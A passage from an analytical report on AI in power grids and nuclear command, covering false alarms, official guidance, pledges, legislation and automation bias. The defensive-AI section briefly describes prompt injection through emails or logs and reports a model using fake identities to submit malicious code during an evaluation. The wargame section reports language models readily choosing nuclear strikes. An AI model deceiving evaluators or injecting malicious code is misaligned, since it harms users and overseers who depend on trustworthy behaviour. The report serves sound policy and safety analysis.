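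Human experts have no such record either, and others can at least challenge a model's figure of 12%. That may justify using AI as a second opinion, but it doesn't show that AI predicts better than human experts, which Peters's argument requires.

### Defensive AI as a target

A defensive AI needs access to whatever it defends, and an intruder who hijacks it gets the same access. The risk depends on the AI's job. A model that searches source code for flaws needs only a copy of the code and can run on a computer with no link to the plant. A monitoring system needs live data, which a one-way data diode can supply. But a system that responds to attacks needs the power to disconnect computers, change settings or install software across much of the network, so an intruder who hijacked it could shut down the plant.

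An attacker may be able to manipulate the AI without breaking into it. Language models can mistake text they are processing for instructions, so an attacker could hide a command in an email or a log entry. An attacker could also corrupt the AI's data. Neuman conceded that nobody could then tell whether the AI's output is right, and concluded that a human must check it. This is hard to reconcile with Neuman's other claim, that human operators can't tell which communication paths are compromised.

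The model may also cause the harm itself. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, used fake identities to submit malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub during a UK government evaluation in July 2026.

Supporters of AI defense reply that ordinary security software also runs with wide privileges, and that the remedy is to give each tool only the access its job requires. This is a good reply for searching code and monitoring, but a weaker one for automated response, because a tool can't stop an attack without permission to make changes.

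### False alarms

Suppose a monitoring system checks a plant once a minute and raises a false alarm on only one check in 100,000. It makes 525,600 checks a year, so it raises about five false alarms a year. If a real attack comes once in ten years and the system always catches it, there will still be about 53 false alarms for every real one. If the system shuts down the plant by itself at each alarm, that means about 53 needless shutdowns in a decade. On a power grid, a needless disconnection could cause the same blackout an attacker wanted.

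Software maintainers already have a milder version of this problem. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Poireault reported that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. That is much worse than the 90.6% accuracy Anthropic reported in May. One possible reason is that Anthropic has since sent thousands of reports that no person had reviewed to maintainers who asked for them.

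An operator can reduce false shutdowns by requiring a second check before any drastic action. If the second check wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, the 53 needless shutdowns fall to about one every 20 years, provided the two checks don't tend to make the same mistakes. The operator can also let AI block a suspicious laptop at once but require a person's approval before it stops a generator, though waiting for approval loses some of the speed that was the reason for automating.

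### The same models help attackers

Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like Mythos Preview. It also warned that a period in which AI finds flaws faster than people patch them would bring new risks.

Patches can add to those risks for anyone who cannot install them. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and by convention the finder of a flaw publishes the details about 45 days after a patch appears. That is usually enough time to update a phone, but a power station that stops for maintenance once a year could be exposed for months.

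Supporters of using AI for defense answer that denying it to utilities won't deny it to attackers. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. DARPA's finalists have also released their systems as open source, so anyone can use them. In the longer run Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders", because developers can use AI to remove flaws before releasing a program.

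Whether defenders gain that advantage depends on how many flaws they fix. If both sides find the same 1,000 flaws and defenders fix 4%, attackers can still use 960. Even if defenders fix 95%, attackers have 50 left, and one may be enough. Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory agrees that digital defence "remains necessary" but expects Project Glasswing to "buy time" at best. A utility with old equipment could use that time to replace the controllers it can't patch, or to add protections that don't depend on software.

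## The case for partial exclusion

Partial exclusion lets AI support a critical system but not make or carry out its decisions. The argument for it is that the proof needed to trust an AI system depends on the job it does.

Suppose a utility tries an AI tool on 300 past equipment faults and it diagnoses all of them correctly. By the rule of three, it could still be wrong as often as once in 100 cases. If the tool only suggests which transformer to inspect first, its mistakes would lead to a few wasted trips, and the crew would discover each one on arrival. If it opens breakers, its mistakes could black out a town within weeks. The test is therefore good enough to justify using the tool to prioritize inspections, but not nearly enough to justify letting it control breakers.

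Restricting AI's role can also reduce what the owner has to prove. If a turbine has a mechanical overspeed trip, the owner only has to prove that the trip works, which is much easier than proving that the AI will never command an unsafe speed.

### Official guidance for industrial systems

CISA and ASD’s ACSC set out a detailed version of this position for operational technology (OT) in December 2025, together with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. They give operators four principles:

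1. Understand AI, including how it fails and how staff lose manual skills when they rely on it.
2. Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, or whether an established tool would do the job.
3. Establish governance and testing, with named people responsible and trials away from working equipment.
4. Build in oversight and fail-safes, so that the plant can return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails.

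Their firmest statement is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because such models can make up plausible but false information. By safety they mean physical safety, so the warning covers judging whether the pressure in a vessel is dangerous but not drafting a maintenance report. They are less strict about AI in general, advising operators to "limit" its active control without a human in the loop.

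The agencies' examples for the Purdue levels follow a similar pattern, with more open-ended AI placed further from the equipment. Sensors and actuators at level 0 only supply data to AI, while language models and agents appear mostly on the business networks. But the small models at level 1 may balance loads or keep a machine in a known safe state. These models act, and arguably make safety decisions, so the agencies' line depends on the type of AI as well as its role.

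The agencies also distinguish passive from active systems. A passive system makes recommendations, which engineers can put through the plant's usual process for approving changes. An active system influences control directly, and the agencies warn that problems can then escalate before operators notice. If AI updates control logic, they want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and points where a person must step in. They prefer designs that push data out of the OT network, so that the AI has no permanent path back in.

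The worked example is a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk listed is replacing parts too early. This is an easy case, because engineers have a month to check each warning. A missed failure would be worse than an early replacement, especially if the company had cut back its own inspections because it trusted the AI.

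None of this is binding. The agencies describe every action in the guidance as voluntary.

### Grid rules that predate generative AI

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has binding Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) security standards for the wholesale power grid. The grid security commentator Tom Alrich writes in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that the standards contain nothing for or against AI. NERC has begun looking for gaps in them and released a roadmap in January 2026. *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists AI among the emerging risks against which NERC set out to evaluate the standards.

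Alrich was responding to a discussion among well-known grid security specialists about how to change the standards to allow AI. Some suggested treating AI agents roughly like staff who have passed a background check and security training. Alrich thinks agents should never control or monitor the grid. Alrich argues that people accept risky technologies such as email because they can assess the risk beforehand and can expect the supplier to fix serious faults or at least warn them. Language models meet neither condition. An agent allowed to switch off a line in an emergency might do so when there is no emergency.

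Alrich's requirement of "100% certainty" for the grid is too strong, since no human operator or relay provides it either. The better argument is that a programmer can find and correct the faulty line in ordinary code, while a supplier who trains a model not to repeat a mistake can't be sure that a slightly different version won't appear later.

Alrich doesn't object to AI that advises people. In Alrich's reading, the CIP standards don't apply to an advisory model, because it can't affect the grid within 15 minutes. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, promotes machine learning that would give operators real-time recommendations and help them decide faster "during critical moments". But an operator who accepts a recommendation after 30 seconds puts it into effect well within 15 minutes. If Alrich's reading is right, the standards impose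 no requirements on this advice even when operators have the least time to check it.

Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory would match the safeguards on AI to the consequences of an error. Their paper on power transmission and distribution, *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, suggests that AI can write customers' energy reports with little supervision, but automatic protection of grid equipment may need a non-AI fallback and a means of manual control. This approach could also cover advice from AI, if bad advice could cause serious damage.

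### Lin's five principles for nuclear weapons

The launch decision itself is the easy part of nuclear policy, according to Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology. Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody has seriously proposed giving that decision to a computer, and that nobody objects to autocomplete in a report about missiles. Most real proposals lie between these extremes, and Lin offers five principles for judging them:

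1. Humans remain the most important element of nuclear command.
2. AI's risks depend on the country's forces and plans. A false warning is more dangerous if a country has missiles that it must launch before an attack destroys them.
3. Countries should not rely on agreements to limit each other's AI, because they could not verify them.
4. Each country can still reduce the risks from its own use of AI.
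5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by flagging concerns about people with access to nuclear weapons for a human to review.

The fourth principle comes with six conditions that make a use of AI less risky: mistakes have minor consequences, companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, they can check it against clear facts, the rest of the system works without the AI, and a separate safeguard can prevent the worst result if the AI fails.

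Predicting which missile parts will wear out meets most of these conditions. Deciding during a crisis whether an attack is under way fails several, because the stakes are enormous, time is short, and nobody can be sure of the answer before the missiles land. Lin cites a false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer. A realistic tape contains the data a real attack would produce. Lin thinks an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack, and that recognising the mistake required looking beyond that data.

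Lin doesn't say how many conditions a use has to meet, only that more is better. Since the conditions measure different things, a simple count could mislead. A system that met every condition except low stakes would score five out of six, but some people would still refuse to give it any role in a launch.

### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, object to any fixed restriction on AI's role. They argue that promising to keep a human in the loop, or to exclude certain types of advanced AI, creates "a false sense of security" because it doesn't guarantee a low risk of an accident. They would instead limit the risk itself, for example to less than one accidental launch in 10 million years, and let each country decide how to meet that limit. AI could take any role that kept the total risk below it.

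The idea comes from civil nuclear power. American regulators used to prescribe specific safety features without working out how likely each accident was. A 1975 study began to estimate those probabilities, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The commission explains the approach with the example of a skydiver's parachute, which must open above 5,000 feet, while the designer chooses between a ripcord and an automatic device.

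Saltini and Pan suggest estimating the risk of a launch with an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows each way it could be caught or missed. In their example, AI invents threat data. Other systems may correct the error, or operators may check the original data. If both safeguards fail, the false threat leads to a recommendation to strike.

With some made-up numbers, suppose AI invents a threat once in ten years, other systems miss one such error in 1,000, operators miss one in 100 of those, and the president acts on one in ten of the rest. The annual risk is

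$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

This one type of fault would use up the entire allowance. If operators came to trust the AI and missed half of the errors that reached them, the risk would be 50 times higher, or one in 200,000 a year. Saltini and Pan's point is that this could happen with a human still in the loop.

An event tree also makes testing look more manageable. Nobody can watch a launch system for 30 million years, but 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to support a failure rate of one in 1,000 for a single safeguard. However, each safeguard's failure rate has to apply to cases where the earlier safeguards have already failed. If a backup uses a model similar to the one it checks, it may miss most of the errors it is supposed to catch.

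The last number is the hardest to estimate, because there is no large set of cases in which presidents received false recommendations to strike. Saltini and Pan admit that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, so they would keep layers of backup. They also accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. A ceiling might also count against the present system, since 75 years without an accidental nuclear war can't show that the risk is anywhere near as low as one in 10 million a year.

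### Reviews that look for AI already in use

To follow any of these rules, a government must know where its nuclear forces use AI. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, AI is already moving into intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. The people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. The group therefore wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out an "AI-informed" version of the existing fail-safe review.

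A fail-safe review is a periodic, comprehensive search for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* notes that a state can conduct one without negotiating with anyone. In 2022, Congress required an independent American review, which the reviewers finished in 2024. NTI has since held workshops on such reviews with officials and experts from China, France, the UK, India and Pakistan.

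In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that human judgment remains central. Reviewers would have to check whether leaders depend on AI-produced assessments, or have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up. A review could find uses of AI that were missed by the people deciding which uses are acceptable, though it doesn't make that decision itself.

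### One detector at three depths

A detector that flags unusual network traffic is a useful test of these rules because the same software can be used in very different ways. Engineers can run it offline, on a separate computer with a copy of last month's data, and discuss the results at a meeting. It can give live advice by reading current traffic and showing an operator which computer to disconnect. It can also act automatically and disconnect the computer itself.

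The first two rows below apply to a detector at a power company, and the last two to one on a nuclear communications network. Most of the entries are inferences from the rules, which do not cover this exact case.

| Rule | Offline study | Live advice | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and ASD’s ACSC | Acceptable if the company protects the data | Acceptable with outward-only data and human checks | Limited, with safety thresholds and a non-AI fallback |
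| Alrich on the CIP standards | Outside the standards | Outside the standards | Covered if it can affect the grid within 15 minutes; Alrich would bar AI agents |
| Lin's six conditions | Meets most | Depends on the time available and whether staff can check the alert | Meets few |
| Saltini and Pan's ceiling | Probably well below it | Depends on how often staff accept false alerts | Depends on whether a wrong disconnection could lead to a launch |

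The rules largely agree about offline study. They differ more over automatic action than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests, because Saltini and Pan could accept automatic action if the numbers were good enough. The consequences also depend on what the detector disconnects, since cutting off a nuclear communications link during a crisis could leave leaders unable to communicate with their forces.

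Live advice is the difficult case. If an alert arrives with an hour to spare, the operator can call the substation and look at other instruments. With 20 seconds, the operator may only be able to accept or ignore the alert.

### When advice works like a command

People who want AI kept out entirely object that humans routinely defer to AI advice, so barring AI from decisions while letting it advise achieves little. Lin describes an extreme version, in which an automated chain takes data from satellites and radars and gives the leader a confident recommendation. This satisfies a promise of human control because a human makes the decision, but the leader has no other information with which to judge the recommendation. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly advice sways people, but the objection has force even without them when the decision-maker has nothing to compare the advice with.

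Alrich answers that anyone who blindly follows an AI agent is naive, and that having such people in grid operations would be a bigger problem than AI. This underestimates automation bias, which can affect competent people who are busy and have seen the system be right many times. Stewart and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI to plan and run the grid may gradually stop understanding the grid itself.

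CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI's output against something independent, such as a temperature reading, a vibration sensor or their own senses. An engineer can walk over to a generator and listen to it. A president can't check a missile launch in person, but satellites and radars detect launches separately. A strict form of partial exclusion could therefore bar AI from processing data from both, so that the president always has one source AI has not processed. This would give up some of the benefit of combining the data, and it would work only if officials had time to compare the two sources.

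### Slow and uneven approval

Supporters of AI-based defence have the opposite complaint, that approving each use separately takes too long. Under the joint guidance, a utility should assess the need for a tool, negotiate disclosure with the vendor, test it on non-production equipment, plan for its failure and keep monitoring it, none of which an attacker does. Nuclear reviews are slower still. Congress ordered the American fail-safe review in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and AI had changed considerably by the time the reviewers finished.

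An approval can also go out of date. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a consultancy's blog post, warns that a vendor's update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering the configuration record that the CIP standards require. The utility's process for approving changes may never detect the change in behavior. A utility could refuse automatic updates, but it would then wait longer for improvements and security fixes.

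The burden also falls unevenly. Stewart and colleagues report that large utilities can test several tools in their own facilities or with research institutions, while small ones often lack the money to experiment and the bargaining power to make vendors adapt their products. Yet small utilities may adopt AI faster in some cases, because regulators watch them less closely. That matters more because the grid increasingly depends on systems that the standards class as "low impact", a NERC finding that Georgoulis reports in *CIP Roadmap*.

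Regulators could approve some uses as a class, which would answer part of the complaint. Any utility could then run a detector on exported data without a separate review, while a tool that disconnects equipment would still need one. Small utilities could also share test results for the same product. These measures would work best for standard tools in low-risk jobs. They would help less with automatic responses to attacks, where supporters of AI-based defence most want speed and where the effect of a wrong action depends on the plant.

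## Nuclear command: whether a human decision keeps AI out

Governments have come closer to promising to keep AI out of nuclear weapons than out of any other critical system. The Arms Control Association lists seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that people will control the use of these weapons. But most of the promises concern the decision to launch, and AI is more likely to enter earlier, through the warnings and advice a leader relies on to make that decision.

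### What governments have promised

The wording varies more than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

| Who and when | Wording | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Warning and advice, the decision, carrying it out |
| US and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
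| Pakistan, in reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, of an unspecified kind |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| US, May 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Warning and advice, carrying out the decision |

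The 2022 text is the broadest because it includes the word "informing". An officer who judges whether a radar track is a missile is informing the president, so on a plain reading the three governments promised human involvement at that stage too.

The officials behind the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of American nuclear policy, may not have thought hard about how much its wording on AI covers. In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, former White House official Chris McGuire recalls that McGuire's suggestion to promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions puzzled Pentagon staff in 2021. McGuire says a similar sentence then got into the review "almost because they had bigger fish to fry". McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to read that sentence as keeping AI out of nuclear command (NC3), because AI will greatly help early warning.

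Shanahan points out that the three-state text doesn't mention AI. Shanahan also found that the US State Department put almost the same sentence in a draft declaration on military AI, but removed every reference to nuclear weapons before publishing it.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed a sentence on human control that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Washington had worked on it for a couple of years. He wouldn't call the result an agreement, only the same sentence appearing in both governments' accounts of the meeting. A year later, China said in a white paper that people must bear "ultimate responsibility" and keep weapons under human control, but didn't specify which steps this covers.

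Russia and Pakistan disagree about the phrase "meaningful human control". Pakistan urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it, but Russia opposes putting it into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it.

The American report of May 2026 keeps the word "informing" from the 2022 wording but drops the phrase "all actions critical to". The 2022 wording required a person at every critical action, whereas one person somewhere in the process could arguably satisfy the new wording. The change may only be an attempt at brevity, and the Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming the old policy.

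All of these texts contain a promise that a human will be present, but none contains a promise to keep AI out. In the conference slides *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) asks what "in the loop" would mean if the president's only source of information were screens driven by GPT. The Biden–Xi sentence would still hold in that case. If an officer read each screen before passing it on, a government could claim to be keeping the 2022 promise as well.

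### American law

Congress has so far passed a statement of policy, not a ban. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the safeguards Congress named include validating communications from command authorities and "requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. Vaddi reads this last requirement as going further than the governments' promises, because the commander who carries out the order would have to act as well as the president. But the provision concerns what happens after the president decides, and according to Vaddi, Congress also encouraged the use of AI before that point, to combine sensor and intelligence data.

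The Senate Armed Services Committee would go further. Its draft of the 2027 defence act would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The draft would not ban using AI to choose nuclear targets. It would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that military AI works as expected, in a year when the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

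A week earlier, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a wider bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). It would bar the Defense Department from using AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to execute a launch. It would still allow AI to help with decisions, including through "analysis, prioritization, recommendations", and it has an exception for cyber defence.

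The bill doesn't define selection, which can be hard to distinguish from recommendation. Suppose a model ranks 400 possible targets and an officer approves the top 50 in an afternoon. The officer has formally selected the targets, but the model has largely determined which ones. Gillibrand's bill also uses the broad definition of AI in US law, so it could prohibit ordinary planning software that contains no machine learning. Neither proposed ban covers AI in early warning, but Gillibrand's bill would regulate it. The bill counts any use relating to nuclear command as high-consequence, and the Pentagon could deploy such AI only after testing, a legal review and a senior official's written approval.

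Neither ban was law in early December 2026. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to open debate on the committee's bill, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee then put forward a new text, dated 8 December (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The launch ban takes effect only if it is in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

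### A warning on its way to the president

A system can leave the decision to a human and still use AI, which is easiest to see by following one warning. Suppose a satellite detects a flash of heat over a foreign missile field.

1. **Detection.** Software decides whether the flash deserves an operator's attention. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. An operator may never see an object that such software rejects.
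2. **Confirmation.** Radars pick up the object. AI could compare its heat signature with those of earlier launches, or check whether a faulty sensor produced the reading.
3. **Assessment.** Officers judge whether the country is under attack. They also draw on intelligence about the other side's intentions, some of which a language model may have summarised.
4. **Advice.** Commanders brief the president and set out the options, which AI may have drafted or ranked. Strategic Command wants this kind of help.
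5. **Decision.** The president chooses.
6. **Execution.** Communications carry the order to the forces. AI could route the message and, if future weapons are autonomous, direct them afterwards.

The Biden–Xi sentence applies to the fifth step. The 2022 text covers all the critical steps. It requires people to take part in them but doesn't limit what AI does there.

People further along the chain see only what earlier steps have let through, often in simplified form. The software in this example might rate the object as 85% likely to be a missile. The officer reports "high confidence" to a commander, who tells the president that the warning centre is confident. Each person has described the previous message fairly, but the president hasn't been told that there is a 15% chance of error or that a model produced the estimate.

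Shanahan worries most about this hidden influence, which can also come from AI in intelligence, conventional weapons and other neighbouring systems. Leaders may have no time to ask about it in a real crisis, so Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That is a sensible minimum, but every later summary would have to repeat the disclosure, and the rule would be hard to apply to a report that only quotes another report prepared with AI.

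Specialists disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Five months later, participants at a roundtable of more than 60 specialists assumed that parts of NC3 already contained AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since some people count older rule-based software as AI and much of NC3 also serves conventional forces. The participants listed eight ways AI could enter nuclear systems. They considered weapons research among the less risky and thought the risk from decision support could be extreme.

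Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A" in some future war, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike their own targets. A human would have decided to begin, but would not have approved each strike. McGuire expects AI to make many decisions once nuclear weapons are flying, "potentially even including employment decisions, but not the initial one".

### Two false alarms

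On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training tape into a live computer. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, none of which had detected a launch, and called off the alert within minutes. By then, fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane had taken off.

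On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles. He also didn't fully trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the heat of rocket engines. Petrov said years later that he had never been completely sure the alarm was false.

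In both cases people checked a second source that the original fault had not affected. AI could do this too, probably faster. In 1979 the result would have depended on which systems the AI was connected to. A model that read only the computer with the tape in it would have produced the same false alarm, while one connected separately to the satellites and radars might have found the discrepancy in seconds.

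Petrov also drew on knowledge that was not in the sensor data, namely that a nuclear war would probably start with a large attack. A programmer could write a rule that made the system doubt any attack with fewer than, say, 20 missiles. But the assumption is less safe than it was in 1983. Hays argues that Russia's repeated nuclear threats may indicate growing interest in limited nuclear use, and a limited strike might involve only a few missiles. An officer who reasoned like Petrov today could be wrong, as could a model that had learned from his example.

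Two good outcomes don't show that human judgment is reliable, because if an officer had believed a false alarm and a war had followed, few people would be left to compare the cases. A person also caused the 1979 alarm. Vaddi argues that nuclear-armed states have since redesigned their systems so that nobody is in Petrov's position, and that false alarms of this kind are now much less likely, though still possible.

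### How likely an alarm is to be real

Even an excellent warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Let $p$ be the chance of an attack on a given day, $d$ the chance that the system detects a real attack, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

If, for illustration, the daily chance of attack were one in a million, and a warning system detected 99.9% of attacks and had a daily false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, there would be about 10 real attacks and 100 false alarms over ten million days. An alarm would be real about 9% of the time. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, there would be about 10 false alarms over the same period, and an alarm would be about as likely to be false as real.

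| Daily chance of attack | Daily false-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 3,650 (once a decade) | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true chance of attack. But they assume fewer false alarms than history suggests. A rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm in about 270 years, whereas the Americans and the Soviets each had one within the same four-year period.

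The last row shows how much an alarm's reliability depends on the chance of attack. If that chance rises to 1 in 10,000 per day, as it might in a severe crisis, the same alarm from the same system is 91% likely to be right. No sensor measures the chance of attack, so someone has to estimate it from diplomacy, troop movements and what the other side's leaders seem to want. Agahi doubts that AI has the political and military understanding to do this, though people may not be good at it either. A crisis could also raise the false-alarm rate, for instance if military exercises or cyberattacks confuse the sensors, and an alarm would then be less likely to be right than the table suggests.

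A better alarm can even increase the danger if leaders come to trust it too much. Suppose a leader would launch in response to one false alarm in 100 under the old system. The daily chance of a mistaken launch is

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

If the system becomes ten times better and the leader, impressed, would now act on one false alarm in five, the chance is

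$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{1}{5{,}000{,}000}$$

The risk has doubled even though the technology has improved. Cutting false alarms tenfold makes a mistaken launch less likely only if people's willingness to act on an alarm rises less than tenfold. Some increase would be justified, since an alarm that is right half the time deserves more attention than one that is right 9% of the time, but even the more reliable alarm wouldn't justify a launch.

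Requiring confirmation from a second sensor helps a great deal if the two sensors are independent. The earlier satellite alarm had a 9% chance of being real. If radar would detect 99.9% of real attacks and wrongly confirm one in 1,000 false satellite alarms, its confirmation would raise that chance to about 99%. But if one AI system interprets both sets of data, it may repeat its mistake. If it would wrongly confirm half of its own false alarms, radar confirmation would raise the chance to only about 17%. In either case, the president would hear that two sensors agree. Keeping AI out of at least one of the two data streams therefore gives more protection than a promise about who makes the final decision.

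### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Whether a human decision keeps AI out of nuclear command depends on how people treat an AI's recommendation. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment on this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

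People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little were prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them more likely to defer to AI, and undoing that would take much deeper training.

It is uncertain whether officers would behave like the experiment's participants, who were members of the public looking at aircraft on a screen, with no lives at stake. Officers have better training but also far more stress and less time. The experiment didn't follow people who had worked with a system for years and seen it be right almost every day. Nor did it measure the chance that a trained officer accepts a false missile warning from a trusted system, which is what a nuclear safety analyst would most like to know.

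Agahi looks for evidence in conventional war. In 2026 the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and find targets in Iran, which made targeting much faster. A strike on 28 February hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats the strike as a warning about acting on assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The strike is weaker evidence about AI in particular, since militaries made similar mistakes before they had AI, as when American planners relied on outdated information and bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But faster targeting leaves less time to notice that information is out of date.

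### Wargames with AI as leaders

Another worry is that the AI's advice would lean towards escalation. The best-known evidence comes from a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, the models chose from a ladder of actions that ran from concessions to all-out nuclear war.

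The models fired at least one tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Tactical weapons are generally meant for military targets on or near a battlefield. All-out attacks on the other side's homeland were rare. No model surrendered or met its opponent's demands, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Claude and Gemini mostly wrote about nuclear weapons as another strategic tool. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets and avoid cities.

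Even if the 21 games were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the headline figure would run from about 76% to almost 100%. The games are not really independent, because the same three models played each other in similar crises. No human players faced the same scenarios, so the study can't show that people would have done better. McGuire told ChinaTalk that AI resorts to nuclear weapons in wargames much more often than humans do. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, replied that human players also tend to use them on the last day. Vaddi said that how often players use them depends on the purpose of the game, because a game about restoring peace after a nuclear attack has to include one.

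The choice of models also matters. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed out that the Claude and Gemini versions were among the companies' cheaper ones, and newer models have since replaced all three. The models also played leaders, a role that no nuclear-armed state proposes to give to AI, so the results are only indirect evidence of how AI would advise leaders. A model that readily chooses limited nuclear strikes may also rank them higher than a human staff would when it lists options for a president. Asking models and experienced planners to rank options for the same crises would test this, and would be closer to the role governments have in mind for AI.

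A human leader does not guarantee restraint. The psychologist Paul Slovic studies "psychic numbing", people's tendency not to become more concerned as more lives are at risk, and "virtuous violence", in which people see killing as morally right. Slovic and Lin (2020) describe how poorly the mind copes with nuclear decisions in the digital age. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic (2026) warns that deceptive AI and the ways people's minds mislead them could together make nuclear war inevitable for as long as the weapons exist.

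Any constant risk of nuclear war makes one "inevitable" eventually, but how long that takes matters. At a 1% annual risk, a nuclear war becomes more likely than not within about 70 years, and at 0.1% within about 700. Slovic agrees that reducing the risk and abolishing the weapons are part of the same path. The more immediate problem for human control is that AI errors and human errors may reinforce each other. For example, a frightened leader who already expects an attack is unlikely to check an AI warning of one for faults.

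### Whether AI would give a president more time

People who want AI in nuclear warning reply that lack of time is one of the greatest dangers. Vaddi argues that AI could detect an attack sooner and combine the intelligence faster, and that even a few minutes would matter to a president choosing between striking back at once and riding out the attack. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 8 to assess the warning, AI that does the work in 2 would leave 6 more minutes for checking and thinking, which the president could also use to call the other country's leader.

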